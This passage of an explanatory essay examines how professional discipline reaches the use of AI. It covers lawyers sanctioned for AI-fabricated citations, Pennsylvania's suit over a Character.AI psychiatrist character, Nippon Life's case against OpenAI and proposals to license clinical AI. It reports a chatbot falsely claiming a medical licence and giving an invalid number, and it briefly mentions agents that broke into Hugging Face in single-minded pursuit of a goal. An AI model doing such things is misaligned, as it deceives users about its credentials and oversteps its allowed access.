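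Societies can still discipline people within these limits, but doing so is slow and expensive, particularly when the person can afford to contest every step. Societies may therefore pursue a junior engineer more readily than a wealthy executive.

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the statement was false and that whoever made it knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. A famous chief executive would find that very hard to prove about a careful disciplinary panel, while an unknown engineer would usually have an easier case. In England, a society sued for defamation would have to prove that what it published was true, or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest.

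Lawyers usually advise societies to publish little, and ACM received such a warning when it considered announcing more of its serious cases. But a punishment kept secret can't serve as a warning to others. A society could reduce the legal risk by announcing only what it had established. For example, "She approved the release before the tests were complete" is much easier to defend than "she put profit before children's lives". The society could also have members agree in advance to publication. In 1932 the English Court of Appeal held that a racehorse trainer could not win damages over the notice of his disqualification in the Jockey Club's own journal, partly because he had accepted the club's rules.

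### The duties of charity trustees

The Royal Society and many other British academies are charities, and the members of their governing councils are trustees. Trustees must act in the charity's interests, further its purposes, use its money responsibly and manage conflicts of interest. They therefore cannot expel a fellow because they dislike him, or decline to expel him because he might make a donation.

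Suppose a council expects expelling an AI executive to lead to a £2 million lawsuit. That money could pay for research fellowships, and a cautious trustee could conclude in good faith that a critical public statement was better value. Trustees rarely get into trouble for doing nothing, which also encourages delay.

Charity law does not prevent a council from disciplining a member, but its trustees must inform themselves, consider the relevant factors and reach a decision that a reasonable body of trustees could reach. Those factors include the damage to the charity's reputation from either keeping or removing the member. A council that is still unsure can ask the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, for formal advice. Trustees who follow that advice are generally protected from claims that they breached their duties, but not from libel suits.

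### Florida's plan to abolish its boards

A legislature can also take away a board's powers. Florida's House Bill 607 would have abolished many professional boards, eventually including the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, and handed their work to state departments. It would also have ended continuing education for most licensed occupations and let many professionals renew every four years instead of every two, according to NSPE.

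The bill's aim was to promote economic growth by removing barriers for businesses and professions, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Industries and Professional Activities* (2025). A subcommittee approved a similar bill by 11 votes to 4 earlier that year, according to the House's analysis of that bill.

Professional bodies fought the new bill. Riggsby's *CLARB Urges Florida Firm Owners to Fight Deregulation Bill* describes a letter-writing campaign by the council of landscape architects' licensing boards. The bill failed in the House Commerce Committee on 13 March 2026, according to Riggsby's *House Bill 607 Fails in Florida Commerce Committee*.

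Engineers objected that a department would know less than a board about whether an engineer's work was competent. The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing, a coalition that also includes architects, surveyors and accountants, accepts that some licensing needs reform but says lawmakers should not treat engineers like florists, whose mistakes affect only individual customers. It cites surveys in which 72% to 92% of voters or business leaders agreed with various pro-licensing statements. The alliance has an obvious interest in preserving licensing, but its distinction between engineers and florists is a good one and fits Sharma's comparison of chatbot users to people crossing a bridge.

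Florida's plan would have largely avoided the antitrust problem that the dentists' board faced, because officials in a state department don't compete with the people they license. The department could still hire engineers to judge technical evidence. Anyone who wants a state to license AI engineers might do better to propose a department with expert advisers than another board elected by the profession, particularly where legislators are trying to abolish existing boards.

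## How professional rules already reach the use of AI

A board for AI engineers would need a new law, and a later legislature could abolish it. Lawyers already answer to courts and regulators that can take away their licences, and many lawyers now write with AI. If a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up, the ordinary duties to check what they sign and not to mislead a court still apply.

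This is probably easiest to see in law, because opponents check citations and judges publish what they find. A doctor who copies an AI system's mistake into a patient's notes leaves much less evidence.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill. About 59% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, and 587 involve lawyers.

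Many courts only issue a warning. Where American lawyers had to pay, the median amount was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where a corrected filing omitted the fake citations but kept the legal claims that rested on them. The judge called this a coverup.

A fine does not stop a lawyer from practising, and only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. Some judges refer cases to the bar, as a Florida appeals court did in August 2026 after finding at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. The court also fined the lawyer, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

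In the four cases below, a body responsible for professional discipline suspended the lawyer.

| Lawyer | Who ordered the suspension | Length | What the lawyer did when the problem surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zachariah Crabill | Colorado's disciplinary judge, November 2023 | A year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days | Did not alert the court, and falsely blamed an intern |
| Jisuh Lee | Ontario's Law Society Tribunal, July 2026 | Six months | Told the court and the regulator that her staff had used ChatGPT |
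| Mike Singh Sethi | The US Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals, September 2026 | Six months | Made false statements to a federal appeals court about his use of AI |
| Arleesha Wilson | Supreme Court of Ohio, November 2026 | Indefinite | Sent the court 1,395 pages of other cases |

All four were dishonest or evasive after the mistake came to light. Lee had not employed an associate since 2020, so there was no such person to blame. The Ontario tribunal said that using AI to prepare a court document is not misconduct in itself. *'Out of character'* (Mach, 2026) reports that the tribunal faulted Lee for not checking the result, but was "extremely troubled" by the lies.

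Sethi's case shows how a punishment in one forum can spread to others. The appeals court had suspended him only from its own cases, but the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026) extended the ban to the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. Sethi could not simply take his immigration clients to a different court, whereas a financial adviser with a bad record can often move to a more forgiving firm.

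### From a brief in Cleveland to a suspension

Wilson's case took about a year and a half. In 2024 she sued the city of Cleveland on behalf of a security company, and the case moved to a federal court. In April 2025 the city asked the judge to dismiss the case, and Wilson filed a brief in reply. About two weeks later the city told the court that four cases in her brief did not exist and that she had quoted words missing from the opinions she cited, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

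The court could not find the four cases either, and gave her until September to produce them. She sent the 1,395 pages, which did not include the cases. At a hearing she offered three other cases, which had slightly different names or came from different years and courts. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked. In October the court ordered her to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by the following March.

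The federal judge's order left her free to take new clients. But the Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association had filed a complaint against her in 2025 over five client matters. Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct heard the case in March 2026 and recommended a suspension. The state's supreme court suspended her on 24 November.

AI was only part of the reason Ohio suspended Wilson. In another of the five matters, she had handled a dispute over a roof so badly that her clients won $625,000 from her for malpractice. Ohio might well have suspended her even if she had never used a chatbot. Lee's case is better evidence of the discipline a lawyer can face for AI misuse alone, because she had a clean record over 30 years. She also had to pay the regulator $10,000 and still faces contempt proceedings.

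### More penalties and more fake citations

The number of cases has kept rising. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October. The worldwide total was about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and it roughly tripled in under ten months. Penalties also grew over the same period, from $5,000 in the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, to six-figure awards and suspensions.

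Discipline may still deter some lawyers. The database counts mistakes that courts noticed, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without a problem. Lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and opponents now know to look for fake cases, so the share of AI-assisted briefs with invented citations could have fallen while the recorded total rose. A better test would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves, since both groups use the same chatbots but only lawyers can lose a licence. If lawyers' share of the mistakes fell as suspensions became more common, that would suggest discipline has some effect.

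The figures do show that penalties have not solved the problem, even in a profession where the mistake is easy to prove and the lawyer responsible has signed the document. One reason is that many of these lawyers did not mean to break a rule. Lee said she had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases until the judge confronted her. Penalties cannot deter people from taking a risk they don't know about, although ignorance becomes a weaker excuse every year.

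Fear of punishment may also encourage lying. Lee blamed her dishonesty on embarrassment and shock. Some courts now try to reward candour. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A board for AI engineers would face the same problem. If it punished every failed safety test harshly, engineers would have a reason to hide the results.

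### Whether lawyers take the blame for the software

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A lawyer caught citing a fake case generated by software might seem to be an example, because the lawyer gets the fine and the bad publicity while the company that made the software keeps its subscription fee.

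This criticism is only partly right for court filings. A lawyer can usually check in a few minutes whether a case exists, and clients pay lawyers to take that care. A lawyer who filed an unreliable trainee's draft without reading the cases it cites would be equally at fault.

The criticism has more force when a company sells its product for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may well do better. In April 2026, a federal appeals court considered the conduct of a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product from the legal publisher Westlaw. The judges warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", so the lawyer still had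 to check the citations.

Punishing users one at a time is also inefficient. Suspending a lawyer might make her and some of her friends more careful, but a company could prevent the same mistake for all its customers by making its product check every citation against a database of real cases.

Courts rarely record which product failed. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Judges could easily improve these records by ordering every lawyer they sanction to name the product and version. After a year or two, insurers and regulators would have a rough list of the products that cause the most trouble, though they would need to adjust for how many people use each one.

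Disciplining professionals for how they use AI is reasonable as long as it isn't the only response. But it doesn't apply when no professional is involved, such as when a member of the public asks a chatbot for medical advice.

### The chatbot that claimed a medical licence

Licensing boards can discipline people who hold a licence and take action against people who do the work without one. This second power allows them to reach an AI company. Although the company has no membership to lose, it also cannot avoid action by resigning, and the board does not have to work out which employee was responsible.

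In June 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states to investigate therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which led the coalition. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. The state's governor called it the first lawsuit of its kind announced by a governor (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*).

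Character.AI lets users create characters for others to talk to. A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It said judging whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor". When he asked about a Pennsylvania licence, it claimed to have one and gave an invalid number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

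Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, no person may practise medicine or "attempt to offer to practice" it without a valid licence. In its petition, the board alleges that Character Technologies practises medicine unlawfully by "allowing" a character to present itself as a doctor. The board can ask a court to stop a violation without showing that anybody was hurt, which makes its case much easier to prove than a malpractice claim. It still has to persuade the court that the company is responsible for what the character said.

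The board wants a preliminary injunction and an order to stop, but no damages. The company says its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). A disclaimer is a decent defence for an obviously fictional character, such as a wizard, but it is much less convincing when the character gives a made-up number when asked directly about its licence.

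The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court they had concerns about any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys. Their filing was a notice rather than a lawsuit, so it does not bind anyone. In early December, the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to the court's approval, and that the service would keep running.

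The lawsuit does not seem to have deterred the rest of the industry. Nearly six weeks after Pennsylvania sued, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* that chatbots on five websites had claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences when journalists prompted them.

### What states are trying to ban

A state can ban chatbots from posing as professionals or ban AI from doing professionals' work, and the difference matters a great deal to AI companies.

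A ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals is easy to justify, since fake licence numbers benefit almost no one. It should also survive a free speech challenge more easily than a rule about what a chatbot may advise. But a company could comply by making a chatbot like Emilie say it is software and changing nothing else in the conversation. The chatbot could then keep giving dangerous medical advice, even if the company's own tests had revealed the problem.

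Some states have stricter rules on AI in mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Illinois's law, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, including over the internet, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes.

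Bans like this one deal with the advice itself, but they could also take useful help away from people who cannot afford a therapist or would wait months to see one. The bans also benefit therapists, as driving out cheaper teeth whiteners benefited North Carolina's dentists. That does not make the bans wrong, but legislators should ask for evidence that the chatbots harm people rather than rely only on what therapists claim.

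Older laws could have an even broader effect. California's position is that "[o]nly human" professionals can hold a medical licence there, according to Alston & Bird (2026), so an AI company could not solve the problem by applying for one. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* describes a private lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's chatbot broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, unlike a character that introduces itself as a psychiatrist, so if a court decided that discussing one person's symptoms counts as practising medicine, almost every general chatbot would regularly break the law.

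### An insurer's case against ChatGPT

The same question has come up in court over legal advice. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to Nippon, she then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and the chatbot's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings, at least one of which cited a case that did not exist.

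Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026 (Pierga 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). Nippon accuses the company of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. People may represent themselves without a licence, but this exception does not cover anyone who helps them. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks Nippon would easily win if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help.

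OpenAI replied that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI described ChatGPT as a useful tool that gives people better access to justice, and argued that software that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon answered that OpenAI is responsible for its own product. It also quoted OpenAI's account of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths to reach it.

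The argument about intent matters mostly to the claims about interference and abuse of the courts. The licensing claim depends more on whether ChatGPT did legal work and whether that work counts as OpenAI's. Kalish points out that Nippon based this claim on a law written for unlicensed individuals. Illinois's later law, from 1917, seems the more obvious choice because it specifically bans corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending on 9 October.

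OpenAI has a point about access to justice. Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer, and two recent studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in over 18% of their filings. A ruling that ChatGPT may not help them would protect insurers from some worthless lawsuits, but it would also leave people with good claims to write briefs unaided. It would be better to hold the company responsible for specific failures, such as inventing a case or telling someone to ignore a binding settlement.

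### Licensing the AI system itself

In a November 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra argue for licensing clinical AI systems much as states license doctors and nurses, which would let AI do some professional work legally. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises the plan. Sharma, by contrast, would license the engineers.

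The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently approves medical AI as a device. This works well for a single-purpose product from one manufacturer, such as software that spots high-risk growths in lung scans. It works less well for generative AI, which can do many jobs and may combine one company's model with another's training and a third's plug-ins.

Under a licensing system, an AI that adjusts patients' doses of a blood thinner would first have to pass technical tests, the equivalent of a doctor's board exams. It would then work under supervision at an approved hospital, in what Bressman and colleagues call an AI "residency". Its licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide whether to use it, and could switch it off if its results worsened.

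The developer would rerun updated tests every year and report patient outcomes. Ideally, a new federal board would oversee the system, the FDA would test products before release, and state medical boards would handle much of the discipline. A board could put the software on probation, demand a fix, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would list disciplined systems in a public database.

The plan also sets out who would be liable for the software's mistakes. If the licence required close supervision, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable. Liability would move to the developer as the software gained independence, and a company that advertised its product as safe to use without a doctor could not then blame the doctor.

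The main objection to licensing software is that it cannot be a professional. It has no career to protect and feels no shame, so the threat of losing a licence will not make it more careful. An opinion piece summarised by CLEAR, an association for professional regulators, in *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* argues for putting duties on the organisations that build and use AI instead of licensing the algorithms. The duties would include testing for accuracy, disclosing limits, keeping records, providing human oversight and paying for foreseeable harm.

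Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, the developer would lose sales if the software lost its licence and could face lawsuits if the software worked independently, so the penalties would fall on people who can respond to them. Revoking a licence protects patients even if it deters no one, because it can stop every copy of a system at once, whereas striking off a doctor stops only one person. A legislature could combine software licensing with duties on the company by making those duties a condition of the licence.

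The comparison with doctors is weaker for updates. A surgeon usually changes little in the months after passing an exam, but a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight. An annual test would often apply to a version that hospitals no longer use. The board would need to require a new test before any significant update reached patients, and hospitals would need a way to go back to the last version that passed.
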